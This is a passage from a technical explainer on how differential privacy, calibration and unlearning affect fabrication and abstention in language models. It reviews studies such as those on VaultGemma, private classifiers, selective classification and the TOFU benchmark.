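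Ramesh and colleagues looked for such patterns by grouping similar claims and identifying groups that drew on at least two articles written from the same title. On AI topics, the non-private version produced 49 recurring supported claims for every 100 recurring unsupported ones, compared with 38 at ε = 16 and 34 at ε = 8. They interpret this as a systematic shift towards particular falsehoods rather than random error.

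The version that was not trained on the articles produced 35 recurring supported claims per 100 unsupported ones, almost the same as the version trained at ε = 8. On science topics the two figures were 89 and 88. The noise added for privacy therefore isn't needed to explain the repetition. A model with no information about AlphaEvolve still has associations with the name, which sounds like a game, and will draw on them each time.

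Repeated falsehoods are harder for users to catch. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard asks a model the same question twice and abstains if the answers disagree, so it would miss a consistent fabrication. The ε = 8 version repeatedly gave a named doctor a leading role in a medical society, sometimes as its founder and sometimes as a former president, with no support in the source.

### Knowledge from before the private training

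Fine-tuning, private or not, made no meaningful difference to GPT-J's performance on its original training data. On 250 articles from that data that were not used in fine-tuning, it scored 29.7 before fine-tuning, 30.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, 29.5 after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 30.6 at ε = 8. This suggests that if a hospital privately fine-tuned a public model on patient notes, the model would still give Einstein's birthday about as reliably as before. The fine-tuning here adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so more extensive private training could do more damage.

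The same property limits the protection. *VaultGemma* points out that private fine-tuning does not erase personal details that a model memorised earlier. If GPT-J had memorised Ilse Tarnbrook's birthday before 2020, it could still reproduce the date after private fine-tuning.

Ramesh and colleagues also argue that the private versions did not just rely on this older knowledge. The private versions' training loss had gone down, and their word predictions differed from the original model's more on the new articles than on old ones. This shows that they learned something, but it may have been mostly the style and vocabulary of such articles, which would fit with their scoring so close to models that never saw the facts.

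### A model trained privately from the start

Fine-tuning is only the last part of a model's training, but VaultGemma was trained entirely with differential privacy, at ε ≤ 2. Ramesh and colleagues gave it the same titles and compared it with four ordinary models.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | AI | Science | Older Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | Gemma 2 mixture | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
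| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Gemma 2 mixture | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | different mixture | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma | 2 billion | different mixture | 49.6 | 51.4 | 29.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | web text up to 2017, no Wikipedia | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scores below every ordinary Gemma model on all three sets, and the gap on the science set, about 11 points, is far larger than any from fine-tuning. But no row isolates the effect of privacy, because Gemma 3 matches VaultGemma in size but not in data, and Gemma 2 matches it in data but has twice as many parameters. A clean test would need another one-billion-parameter model with VaultGemma's data and design, trained without differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues judged that they could not feasibly do controlled training at this scale.

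They also assume that the Gemma models were probably trained on all the test articles, which can't be true of the AI set. Its topics include GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, and Gemma 2 came out in 2024. Neither VaultGemma nor Gemma 2 had training data on such topics.

More surprisingly, VaultGemma did no better on science topics than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that was trained on none of the articles. Their average scores were statistically indistinguishable, and GPT-2 XL did slightly better on the worst article per topic. On AI topics, VaultGemma led by more than 15 points. Repetition in the training data may explain the difference. Thousands of web pages discuss ChatGPT, so private training can pick up facts about it, but few discuss science topics such as Zodletone Mountain or the cancer exodus hypothesis. Ramesh and colleagues didn't measure how often each topic occurs in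 the training data, so this explanation is a conjecture.

Google's own tests also show the largest loss in factual recall. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, *VaultGemma* reports that the model answered 11.2 per cent correctly, against 39.8 for Gemma 3 and 6.0 for GPT-2. VaultGemma's score is 28 per cent of Gemma 3's. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, it scores 51.8 against 71.3. After subtracting from both scores the 25 per cent that random guessing would earn on four options, VaultGemma's is about 58 per cent of Gemma 3's. Google compares the model's overall usefulness to that of non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The TriviaQA score counts only correct answers, so it doesn't distinguish fabrications from blanks or nonsense among the other 89 per cent.

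Google's researchers tested whether the model had memorised its training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised passages, even when they allowed small differences, while every non-private Gemma model reproduced some.

### Where the noise sends the probability

Ramesh and colleagues first studied where a lost fact's probability goes in a toy bigram model like those of Miao and Kearns. Each statement combined one of 40 people, one of 25 foods and one of 25 places. Of the 25,000 possible statements, they designated 2,000 as true. They built the model by counting how often each word followed another in 200 of the true statements. They then added random noise to every count, including those for pairs that never occurred, and set negative results to zero. Fabrication rose steadily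 as the noise increased.

Suppose a person appears in one statement, with one food. Without noise, the model always pairs that person with that food. At ε = 1 the noise has an average size of 3. The 24 foods that never occurred with this person then have counts averaging about 1.5 each, or 36 in total, while the real food's count averages about 2. The real food's share drops from 100 per cent to around 5, barely more than the 4 per cent it would get from a random guess. With unlimited noise the model would pick statements at random, and 92 per cent of them would be false. The toy model cannot abstain, so all the displaced probability goes to another person, food or place.

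The fine-tuned versions of GPT-J show a similar spread. Ramesh and colleagues counted how many tokens it takes to cover 90 per cent of the probability for the next token. They also computed the effective vocabulary size, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the distribution. If a model divides its probability evenly among eight tokens, exp(H) is 8. Both measures were higher in the private versions and rose as the privacy budget shrank.

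A flatter distribution doesn't by itself produce more falsehoods. The private versions' distributions were also flatter on the old Wikipedia articles, but their FactScores there did not fall. One reason may be that the most likely tokens remained the most likely after the flattening. If the probability of "14 March" as Einstein's birthday falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the model will still usually write it. The main tests strengthened this effect by sampling at a temperature of 0.3. At that setting, if one token is twice as probable as another, the model picks it about ten times as often.

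The private and non-private versions differed more in their likely next tokens on new articles than on old ones. For each position in the text, Ramesh and colleagues listed the tokens covering 90 per cent of each version's probability, then divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. At ε = 16 this ratio averaged 0.71 for old articles and 0.62 for new ones, and the figures at ε = 8 were nearly identical. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the displaced probability goes to wrong alternatives when the model writes about unfamiliar material.

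That explanation is plausible, but the overlap figures can't confirm it. The non-private version had learned the new articles, so any model that hadn't would overlap less with it on those articles, whether or not noise was added in training. The overlap also barely differs between the two privacy budgets, while the AI scores differ by more than two points. A stronger test would measure the same overlap for the version fine-tuned only on other articles.

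Ramesh and colleagues also tried a published method that adds less noise to parameters it rates as important, though they found gaps in its proof of privacy. The method made no meaningful difference to the FactScores.

### How many repetitions does a fact need?

Ramesh and colleagues tested how much repetition a model needs to learn a fact despite the noise. They invented 30 facts, such as the capital of a fictional country called Zephyria, and trained the small model GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per pass, with five facts at each frequency. They counted a group of facts as learned when the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least one half.

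Without differential privacy, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass through the training data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. A GPT-2 trained from random parameters needed 30 repetitions at ε = 1,311 and learned none of the facts at any stricter privacy budget.

The paper gives two thresholds for the pretrained GPT-2 at ε = 1,311: 30 repetitions in one sentence and 7 in another. Its appendix doesn't resolve the conflict, but it confirms that the pretrained model learned from fewer repetitions than the one trained from scratch, whose threshold was 30, so 7 is more likely to be right.

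These thresholds are much harsher than the privacy guarantee requires, since at ε = 13 it sets no useful limit on learning from even one record. The failure comes from how DP-SGD works on a very small dataset. Each pass covered only 580 sentences, including all the repetitions, and GPT-2 trained on batches of about 64. Relative to the clipping limit, the noise left after averaging over a batch was roughly 9,000 times as large as in VaultGemma's training, which used batches of 518,000. VaultGemma answered 11 per cent of trivia questions at ε = 2, so models can learn facts below ε = 13. It is probably still true in general that a model needs more repetitions under a stricter privacy budget, and fewer if it already knows the language.

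The experiment measures learning, not fabrication. A low probability for the right capital doesn't show whether the model would name another city, produce nonsense or stop.

### When the private text is in front of the model

A model can also use private information without training on it. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents, which might include Ilse's newsletter, and adds them to the prompt. To protect such documents, a developer can add noise when the model chooses its words. The noise doesn't change the model's parameters, but it weakens the documents' influence on the answer.

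*PEARL* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2026) found that private word selection alone also increased fabrication significantly when a model writes from retrieved documents. Both fabrication and leaks of personal details correlated with the confidence gap, which measures the conflict between what the documents suggest and what the model would have written without them. The paper's system uses this gap to concentrate protection on passages with personal information and to rewrite unreliable sentences. The paper reports less fabrication with the privacy guarantee intact, so the increase is avoidable, at least in this setting.

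Takahashi and Hiraoka (2026), in *PrivCert*, studied reports that summarise a private collection of records. A typical claim is that reviews of some kind of business commonly mention slow service. They counted a claim as unsupported if too few records backed it. For a collection of chatbot conversations, the threshold was 5 per cent. At ε = 10, between 62 and 99 per cent of the claims from existing private text generators were unsupported across court cases, conversations and Yelp reviews. A generator with no access to the records did worse, at 94 to 100 per cent. The study did not include a non-private generator that could read the records, so it can't show how many of the unsupported claims were caused by privacy. An unsupported claim is also not always false in the ordinary sense, since it may describe a few records accurately.

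Their alternative system can abstain. It generates candidate statements without using the data, privately estimates how many records support each one, and publishes only those whose estimated support exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. At ε = 10, at most 1.4 per cent of the published statements lacked support. The system published 75 per cent of the candidates for the Yelp reviews, 40 per cent for the court cases and 22 per cent for the conversations.

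Tightening the budget to ε = 1 cut the last figure to 5 per cent, and 30 per cent of the published claims then lacked support. The filter still stopped about 98 per cent of unsupported candidates. But roughly 70 of every 100 candidates were unsupported, so one or two of those were among the five or so that passed. Ilse's birthday would almost never pass such a filter in a large collection, because a single newsletter falls far below the threshold.

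## Are privately trained models confident when wrong, and can they abstain?

A model that has lost Ilse's birthday might still give its guess a low probability. Software around the model could then check that probability and print "I don't know" instead of a date. Most research on this idea concerns privately trained classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. They tend to be overconfident, and they must decline many questions to match the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. Private language models seem less overconfident at first, because their probabilities are more spread out than those of ordinary language models.

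### Near-certainty in private classifiers

In *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on four text classification tasks, once at ε = 8 and once without privacy. In one task, QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

They measured calibration by sorting the answers into bins by confidence. For each bin b, they compared the average confidence with the share of correct answers, then averaged the differences:

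calibration error = Σ (answers in b / all answers) · |accuracy in b − confidence in b|

| Task | Accuracy, no privacy | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Calibration error, no privacy | Calibration error, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.4% | 82.8% | 0.070 | 0.166 |
| QNLI | 91.4% | 85.0% | 0.028 | 0.149 |
| QQP | 90.4% | 86.9% | 0.089 | 0.130 |
| SST-2 | 93.2% | 89.2% | 0.043 | 0.105 |

On every task, the private model's calibration error almost equals its share of wrong answers. On QNLI, it gets 15.0 per cent of answers wrong and its calibration error is 0.149. This happens when a model is close to 100 per cent confident in every answer, and Zhang and colleagues' histograms show nearly all answers at that confidence level. The model's confidence alone would therefore give a user almost no warning of a mistake.

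The effect varied more for images. On Food101, a set of food photographs, the calibration error was 0.154 with private training and 0.035 without it. On two other image sets, the private models were only slightly worse calibrated.

Lower accuracy doesn't explain the overconfidence. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the ordinary training early to bring the two models' accuracy within one point of each other, the gap in calibration remained. Overfitting doesn't explain the overconfidence either, because the private model was about as badly calibrated on its training data as on new data.

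### Why clipping can cause overconfidence

When Zhang and colleagues kept the noise of DP-SGD but removed the clipping, calibration error fell sharply and accuracy rose. When they instead raised the clipping limit while holding ε fixed, calibration improved greatly on a toy problem with two-dimensional data but only slightly on RoBERTa. Developers can't drop clipping, because the privacy guarantee depends on it.

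A simplified calculation suggests how clipping produces the effect. Suppose 100 training examples look identical to the model, and 85 of them have label A and 15 have label B. If the model gives A the probability p, each A example pushes p up with a strength of 1 − p, and each B example pushes it down with a strength of p. Ordinary training settles where the pushes balance:

85 · (1 − p) = 15 · p, so p = 0.85

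The model is then perfectly calibrated. Now clip every push at 0.1. At p = 0.85 both kinds of push exceed the limit, so 85 upward pushes of 0.1 face 15 downward pushes of 0.1, and p keeps rising. The balance comes only when

85 · (1 − p) = 15 · 0.1, so p ≈ 0.98

Clipping weakens the few large corrections from the B examples much more than the many small pushes from the A examples. But noise is as likely to push p up as down. Real gradients depend on more than the error in p, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

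*On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) had already linked the type of clipping to how well private training converges. It offers an alternative, global clipping, which shrinks gradients by the same factor instead of cutting only the long ones. When Zhang and colleagues tried global clipping, the calibration error fell from 0.154 to 0.102 on Food101 but stayed at 0.149 on QNLI.

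### Correcting the confidence afterwards

A simpler remedy worked better. Zhang and colleagues held back 10 per cent of the training data, trained the classifier privately on the rest, and used DP-SGD on the held-back part to fit a small correction to the classifier's scores. They tried temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number T and lowers the confidence when T is above 1, and Platt scaling, which multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds learned offsets.

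The correction doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because each record is in only one of the two parts. Both steps can use the full budget of ε = 8, and the combined procedure still satisfies ε = 8. Splitting the data leaves a slightly smaller training set, which lowered accuracy on QNLI from 85.0 to 84.6 per cent. On the same task, private Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.149 to 0.031, close to the ordinary model's 0.028, and private temperature scaling cut it to 0.092. Across seven text and image tasks, private recalibration reduced the error by a factor of 3.1 on average.

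The correction worked poorly on unfamiliar questions. Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier trained on MNLI, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts such as matching words. The private classifier got 52 per cent right, barely better than chance, with a calibration error of 0.479. After private Platt scaling, the error was still 0.348, which corresponds to an average confidence of about 87 per cent. The ordinary classifier was overconfident too, with 67 per cent accuracy and an error of 0.269. A correction fitted to typical questions may also fail on questions about people the model knows nothing about.

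### One outlier among 1,000 ordinary points

In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023), Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues built an example in which stricter privacy makes a model more confident in a wrong answer. They drew 1,000 points with one label from around the centre of a plane, and a single point with the other label from around a spot ten units to the right. They then trained a logistic regression on these data. This classifier divides the plane with a straight line and is more confident about points farther from the line.

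Without privacy, the classifier drew its boundary between the crowd and the outlier and labelled both correctly. At ε = 7, 3 and 1, it gave the outlier the crowd's label, and its confidence in that wrong label rose as ε fell. A system that abstained at low confidence would therefore have caught this error less often as privacy got stronger.

The definition of differential privacy explains the result. Without the outlier, the data contain only one label, so a classifier trained on them would predict that label for every input. The stricter the privacy budget, the closer the private classifier must stay to that classifier. The example is extreme because the outlier is the only member of its class. For Ilse's birthday, a model trained without her record would have many other people's birthdays in its training data, and nothing to favour any one date for her. Privacy pulls a model towards what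 it would have predicted without the record, which may be a confident default or an even spread over possible answers.

### Abstaining on the same privacy budget

Rabanser and colleagues studied selective classification, in which each of a classifier's answers gets a score for how doubtful it is. The system answers if the score is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. Its performance is measured by its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its accuracy on those questions. Lowering the threshold usually raises accuracy and never increases coverage.

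Some ways of computing the score don't weaken the privacy guarantee. Under differential privacy's post-processing property, any calculation on the output of a private procedure keeps the same guarantee, provided the calculation doesn't go back to the private data. A system can therefore read off the probability of the top label, or run the classifier several times with random parts switched off and see whether the answer changes. Methods that alter the training objective within a single run don't weaken the guarantee either, because DP-SGD gives the same guarantee for any objective.

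Methods that train on the data repeatedly do use more of the privacy budget. A deep ensemble trains several classifiers from different starting points and averages their predictions. For M classifiers, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of M, so each member of an ensemble of five with a total budget of ε = 3 gets only about 1.3. SelectiveNet has the same problem because it trains a separate classifier for each target coverage. Splitting the data among an ensemble's members avoids this but leaves each member with a fraction of the examples. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, found that these split ensembles were less accurate and worse at abstaining than ordinary private ensembles.

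The method that did best overall takes its ensemble from a single training run. It works as follows.

1. Save T copies of the model at intervals during private training.
2. Give the question to the final model and record its answer, L.
3. Give the same question to each saved copy. Set a_t to 1 if copy t disagrees with L, and to 0 if it agrees.
4. Give later copies more weight, v_t = (t/T)^k, where k is a number that the developer chooses.
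5. Add up v_t · a_t over all the copies. Answer L if the sum is at or below the threshold, and abstain if it is above.

With ten copies and k = 2, if only copies 1 and 2 disagree with the final answer to a question, the sum is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If only copies 8 and 9 disagree on another question, the sum is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the system answers the first question and abstains on the second, because the model was still changing its answer near the end of training. The standard privacy calculation for DP-SGD already covers every intermediate model, so using the saved copies does not increase ε. In tests without differential privacy, Rabanser found that values of k from 1 to 3 worked best, and that ten copies were enough for a system that declines no more than 30 to 50 per cent of questions.

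The method detects unstable answers, which aren't always wrong, and it can miss wrong answers that are stable. A private model might label the outlier in the earlier example as an ordinary point in every saved copy. The sum would then be zero, so the system would give the wrong label instead of abstaining. The same could happen with a language model that describes AlphaEvolve as a video game throughout training.

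### The coverage that privacy costs

Rabanser and colleagues asked how many questions a private classifier can answer if it has to match the accuracy of an ordinary classifier that answers all of them. They trained image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-18, on four sets of pictures. These are the results for the saved-copies method:

| Pictures | Coverage at ε = 7 | Coverage at ε = 3 | Coverage at ε = 1 |
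|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 78% | 72% | 59% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 93% | 83% | 30% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 26% | 20% | 4% |

They summarise the loss of coverage at ε = 7 and ε = 3 as 20 to 30 per cent. That is fair or slightly pessimistic for the first three rows, but it doesn't fit CIFAR-10, where no method in the comparison kept more than 29 per cent coverage even at ε = 7. At ε = 1, the other methods in the comparison had zero coverage on CIFAR-10, because no threshold brought them up to the ordinary classifier's accuracy.

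The CIFAR-10 figures probably overstate how much accuracy a classifier has to lose when trained privately. These classifiers trained on batches of only 128 pictures, while private training usually needs batches of thousands to work well. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, built on features from a network already trained on other images, reached 79.5 per cent accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 83.0 per cent without privacy. It would therefore have had much less lost accuracy to recover by abstaining.

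A private classifier may need to abstain more simply because it makes more mistakes, or it may also be worse at identifying its mistakes. To separate the two, Rabanser and colleagues compared each classifier with a perfect ranking of its own answers, which would put every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. With such a ranking, a classifier that gets 60 per cent of all questions right would keep 100 per cent accuracy up to a coverage of 0.6, and its accuracy at any higher coverage c would be 0.6/c. The score is the area between this ideal curve and the actual one, so lower is better. For the saved-copies method, the score rose on CIFAR-10 from 0.009 without privacy to 0.098 at ε = 7 and 0.152 at ε = 1, and on clothing from 0.007 to 0.021 and 0.032.

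Rabanser and colleagues conclude that privacy harms abstention beyond its effect on accuracy, but the score doesn't fully separate the two effects. A system that abstains at random has the same accuracy a at every coverage, which gives it a score of a · ln(1/a). That is 0.05 for a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy and 0.31 for one with 60 per cent. A less accurate classifier can therefore get a much worse score even if its ranking is no worse. The outlier example shows that privacy can damage the ranking, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the lost coverage comes from that damage.

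### Calibrated but unable to choose

Recalibration makes a model's average confidence match its accuracy, but deciding when to abstain also depends on how the model's confidence ranks its answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 99.9 per cent confidence, and 85 are correct. Recalibration lowers every confidence to 85 per cent, so the model is now perfectly calibrated, but its correct and wrong answers still have the same confidence. If the system abstains below 80 per cent, it still gives all 15 wrong answers, and if it abstains below 90 per cent, it withholds all 100 answers, including the 85 correct ones.

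Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that this limit applies to any correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. At a given coverage, the system answers the same questions before and after the correction, so it makes the same mistakes.

Temperature scaling is nearly such a correction. With two labels, as in QNLI, confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores, and dividing every difference by the temperature T preserves their order. Private temperature scaling therefore lowered calibration error on QNLI without changing which answers a system would decline first.

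With many labels, temperature scaling can change the order of questions ranked by confidence. Suppose the model gives its top answer to one question 62 per cent and divides the rest evenly among 38 others. On a second question, it gives 60 per cent to one answer and 40 per cent to another. At T = 2 the top confidences become 17 and 55 per cent, which reverses the order. Such reversals can help a little, but Rabanser and Papernot found the benefit small in practice. In their tests of three networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. These networks were not private, but the mathematics of the correction is the same for private ones.

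Platt scaling can reorder answers more freely because it treats the labels differently, but this isn't necessarily an advantage. Rabanser and Papernot advise against vector scaling, a similar method with separate weights for each label, because earlier experiments found that it consistently made the ranking worse. Zhang and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy but not ranking, so their low error of 0.031 on QNLI doesn't show whether the corrected classifier would abstain on the right questions.

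Calibration still helps set the threshold. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. A classifier that is about 99.9 per cent confident in every answer would never abstain at t = 0.9, even if tiny differences in confidence ranked its doubtful answers last. Recalibration would make those differences large enough to use.

In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, deep ensembles improved the ranking most, but they use much of the privacy budget in private training. Rabanser and Papernot also describe adding a small network that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. A developer could train this network with DP-SGD on held-back data, which would use no extra privacy budget by Zhang and colleagues' argument about separate parts. Neither group tested this on a private model.

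### Overconfident classifiers and flatter language models

A model can have a flat distribution and still be overconfident, so the flatter distributions that Ramesh and colleagues found in their private versions of GPT-J need not contradict the near-certainty of private classifiers. Suppose an ordinary model gives "9 March" a probability of 95 per cent, while a private one gives "21 August" 30 per cent and spreads the rest over other dates. The private model's distribution is much flatter, but the model is still badly overconfident, because a date chosen without any information would be right only 1 time in 365, or 0.3 per cent of the time. Ramesh and colleagues measured how spread out GPT-J's predictions were, not whether its confidence matched its accuracy.

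The causes may differ too. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of classifiers to clipping, while Ramesh and colleagues attribute the flattening to noise. Noise is certainly the cause in their bigram model, which involves no clipping, but in GPT-J, clipping and fewer updates could also have made the private versions' next-word predictions less confident.

Clipping probably also acts differently in a language model. For a classifier, each record is one prediction, so clipping reduces the influence of the examples the model gets most wrong. For GPT-J, each record was a sequence of up to 512 tokens, and clipping shrank the combined gradient of all its predictions by the same factor, so wrong predictions kept their influence relative to right ones in the same sequence. Clipping could still reduce the influence of whole sequences that the model predicted poorly, but it was less likely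 to create the imbalance in the example with labels A and B.

The type of output also matters. A QNLI classifier has two labels, so any probability taken from one goes to the other. A language model distributes probability over tens of thousands of tokens, many of which can lead to the same fact in different words. If it splits its probability between "was born on" and "came into the world on", its distribution is flat at that point, even though it may be certain of the date. A flat distribution is therefore a poor signal for abstention unless the system can separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording.

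A model's uncertainty about facts can also disappear as it generates text. At the low temperature that Ramesh and colleagues used, a model usually writes the most likely token even when it is uncertain. An 80-word article involves roughly 100 such choices, and each token becomes context for the next. Once the model has written that AlphaEvolve is a game, it may be quite confident that the next sentence should describe enemies.

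Fluent, predictable text doesn't indicate accuracy either. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. On science topics, GPT-J trained at ε = 16 often had lower average perplexity than the non-private version, although its average FactScore was lower. A filter that rejected only high-perplexity text would miss many of its fabrications.

A direct comparison with the classifiers would require short factual questions. Researchers could record the probability a private language model gives each answer and check how often its answers are right, separately for facts that appear once, ten times and a thousand times in the training data. Ramesh and colleagues came closest with their experiment on invented facts, but they recorded only the probability of the correct answer.

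### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. In the common version, the developer runs the model on held-back examples, measures how badly each correct answer fits the model's predictions, and uses these measurements to decide how many answers to include for a new question. A larger set indicates more uncertainty. If a model has no information about Ilse's birthday, a set with a 90 per cent chance of containing it needs about 329 dates. Software could make the model abstain whenever the set contains more than one date.

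The cut-off comes from people's data, so it needs protection too. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (2026) presents a procedure that protects the data and still guarantees the chosen probability. According to the paper, existing private methods divide the data, which leaves fewer examples for training, and add noise to protect the cut-off, which makes the sets less reliable unless the developer tightly controls the noise. Noise can also make the sets larger, which here would mean more abstentions.

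The guarantee is an average over all questions, which limits its value for rare facts. If 5 per cent of questions concern people like Ilse, the sets could miss the right answer to every one of those and still contain the right answer for 90 per cent of all questions. The guarantee also depends on new questions coming from the same source as the held-back examples. It suits questions with a list of possible answers better than requests for an article, where nobody can list all the alternatives.

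### Training a private language model to say "I don't know"

Zhang et al. and Rabanser et al. worked with classifiers, and Ramesh et al. did not train their language models to decline to answer. These experiments don't show whether a private language model can learn to say "I don't know" at the right moments, but the definition of differential privacy puts some limits on how it could.

A private model can't learn to abstain person by person. A training example that pairs the question about Ilse's birthday with "I don't know" is itself a record, so the privacy guarantee limits its effect. If the model would abstain on that question 10 per cent of the time without the record, then at ε = 2 adding it can raise the rate to at most 74 per cent, and the actual increase is probably much smaller. The model can still learn a general habit of abstaining about obscure people, because it can learn that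 from thousands of records together.

One way to teach a model to abstain is to test the finished model on public questions and train it to abstain on the ones it gets wrong. Preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, could use the same questions and rank "I don't know" above a wrong date. Neither approach uses the private data again, so both leave ε unchanged. But the model then has to apply what it learned on public questions to private ones, and the results on HANS suggest that corrections don't always carry over.

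It might work better to set aside some private records, ask the private model about the people in them, and use DP-SGD to train it to abstain where it fails. This would be misleading for an ordinary model, which may have memorised the people in its training data and so answer questions about them far more accurately than questions about the people held back. A private model trained with a strict budget learns almost nothing specific from any single record, so it should do about equally badly on both groups. Zhang and colleagues found that private classifiers were about as miscalibrated on training data as on new data, which fits this expectation, though their budget of ε = 8 gives a much weaker guarantee than ε = 2 would.

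## Would a model that never saw the data say that it does not know?

Unlearning has a different target from private training. Under the exact definition, it succeeds when the unlearned model behaves like the retrained baseline, including its guesses. If a model that never saw the village newsletter would make up a birthday for Ilse, a perfectly unlearned model will make one up about as often. Retraining a large commercial model just to test its answers about her would be far too expensive, so researchers study small models instead.

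### Two hundred invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made the baseline practical by using invented people as the data to forget. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. When it chose the details freely in a first attempt, most of the authors were born in the 1970s, and their book titles often used words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". The researchers then fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, which made the profiles much more varied and harder to guess.

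TOFU fine-tunes two language models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 questions about its fictional authors. The forget set is 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, and the baseline is the same starting model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Building the baseline therefore requires repeating only a short fine-tuning run, not the whole training. Since the authors appear nowhere else, the baseline has never seen the ones in the forget set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

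To compare an unlearned model with the baseline, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer)

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. One question is about the genre of Carmen Montenegro, an author of historical fiction. If a model gives the correct genre an adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong genres an average of 0.3, its truth ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A model with no information about her should have a ratio nearer 1. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two models' truth ratios across the whole forget set, and unlearning passes if the difference is not significant.

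This test can't distinguish abstention from fabrication. Suppose one model says "I don't know" 99 per cent of the time and another always names a genre, but in each model historical fiction is as likely as romance. Their truth ratios will be almost the same if the two genre answers are of similar length. To learn how a model that never saw the data would respond to a user, somebody has to read its answers.

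### What the ignorant model answers

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a baseline model that had never seen the invented authors it was asked about. One of them, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, has a civil engineer for a father and an unemployed mother. The baseline answered that the father was a renowned makeup artist and the mother a dedicated research scientist. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classed 74 per cent of the baseline's answers on the forget set as hallucinations. The other 26 per cent could include lucky guesses, vague statements and abstentions.

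The baseline's answers still had an average word overlap of 0.41 with the right ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is little evidence that the baseline knew the answers, since Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it had seen any of the authors, probably because answers tend to repeat words from the question.

The 74 per cent cannot be taken as the rate for all models that never saw the data, because it depends on how the baseline was fine-tuned. With 20 authors in the forget set, TOFU's baseline is fine-tuned on 3,600 questions about 180 other authors who were absent from its earlier training, each with a detailed answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work by Kang and colleagues, who found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples from its fine-tuning. TOFU's baseline was therefore trained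 to give confident answers about unfamiliar people. It might well have abstained if the answers in its fine-tuning data had been "I don't know".

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view of a model that never saw the data. It assumes that a current chat model that doesn't hallucinate will refuse or admit ignorance when it lacks an answer, and so treats refusal as a sign of successful unlearning. This reasoning depends entirely on the assumption that the model doesn't hallucinate.

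Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested language models on names of varying fame. For little-known names, one group of models mostly refused, while another always produced a confident-looking biography. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found almost no refusals in a family of Polish models, even for made-up names. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, declined twice, and the others never did.

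The calibrated learner of Kalai and colleagues falls between these groups, because it abstains at the same rate as its source text. How often a real model abstains also depends on later training, so two developers could both unlearn Ilse's newsletter perfectly and still have only one of their models fabricate answers about it while the other abstains.

### Maximum entropy as a different target

Yuan and colleagues call a method untargeted if it specifies only what the model should stop outputting, as gradient ascent does. Such methods try to undo training to recover the baseline. The researchers object that nobody knows what the baseline of a large model would output, partly because nobody can find and remove every passage about a person in the training data. Where a baseline does exist, as in TOFU, it fabricates. They add that false answers could spread and force the person to reveal the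 facts to correct them, as Ilse would if she had to publish the birthday she wanted removed.

Their alternative gives the model a definite target, the behaviour of a network with random parameters. For every token of a forget-set question and its answer, training pushes the model's next-token probabilities P towards an even spread U over all K tokens in the vocabulary. The loss for one position is

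KL(P ‖ U) = ln K − H(P)

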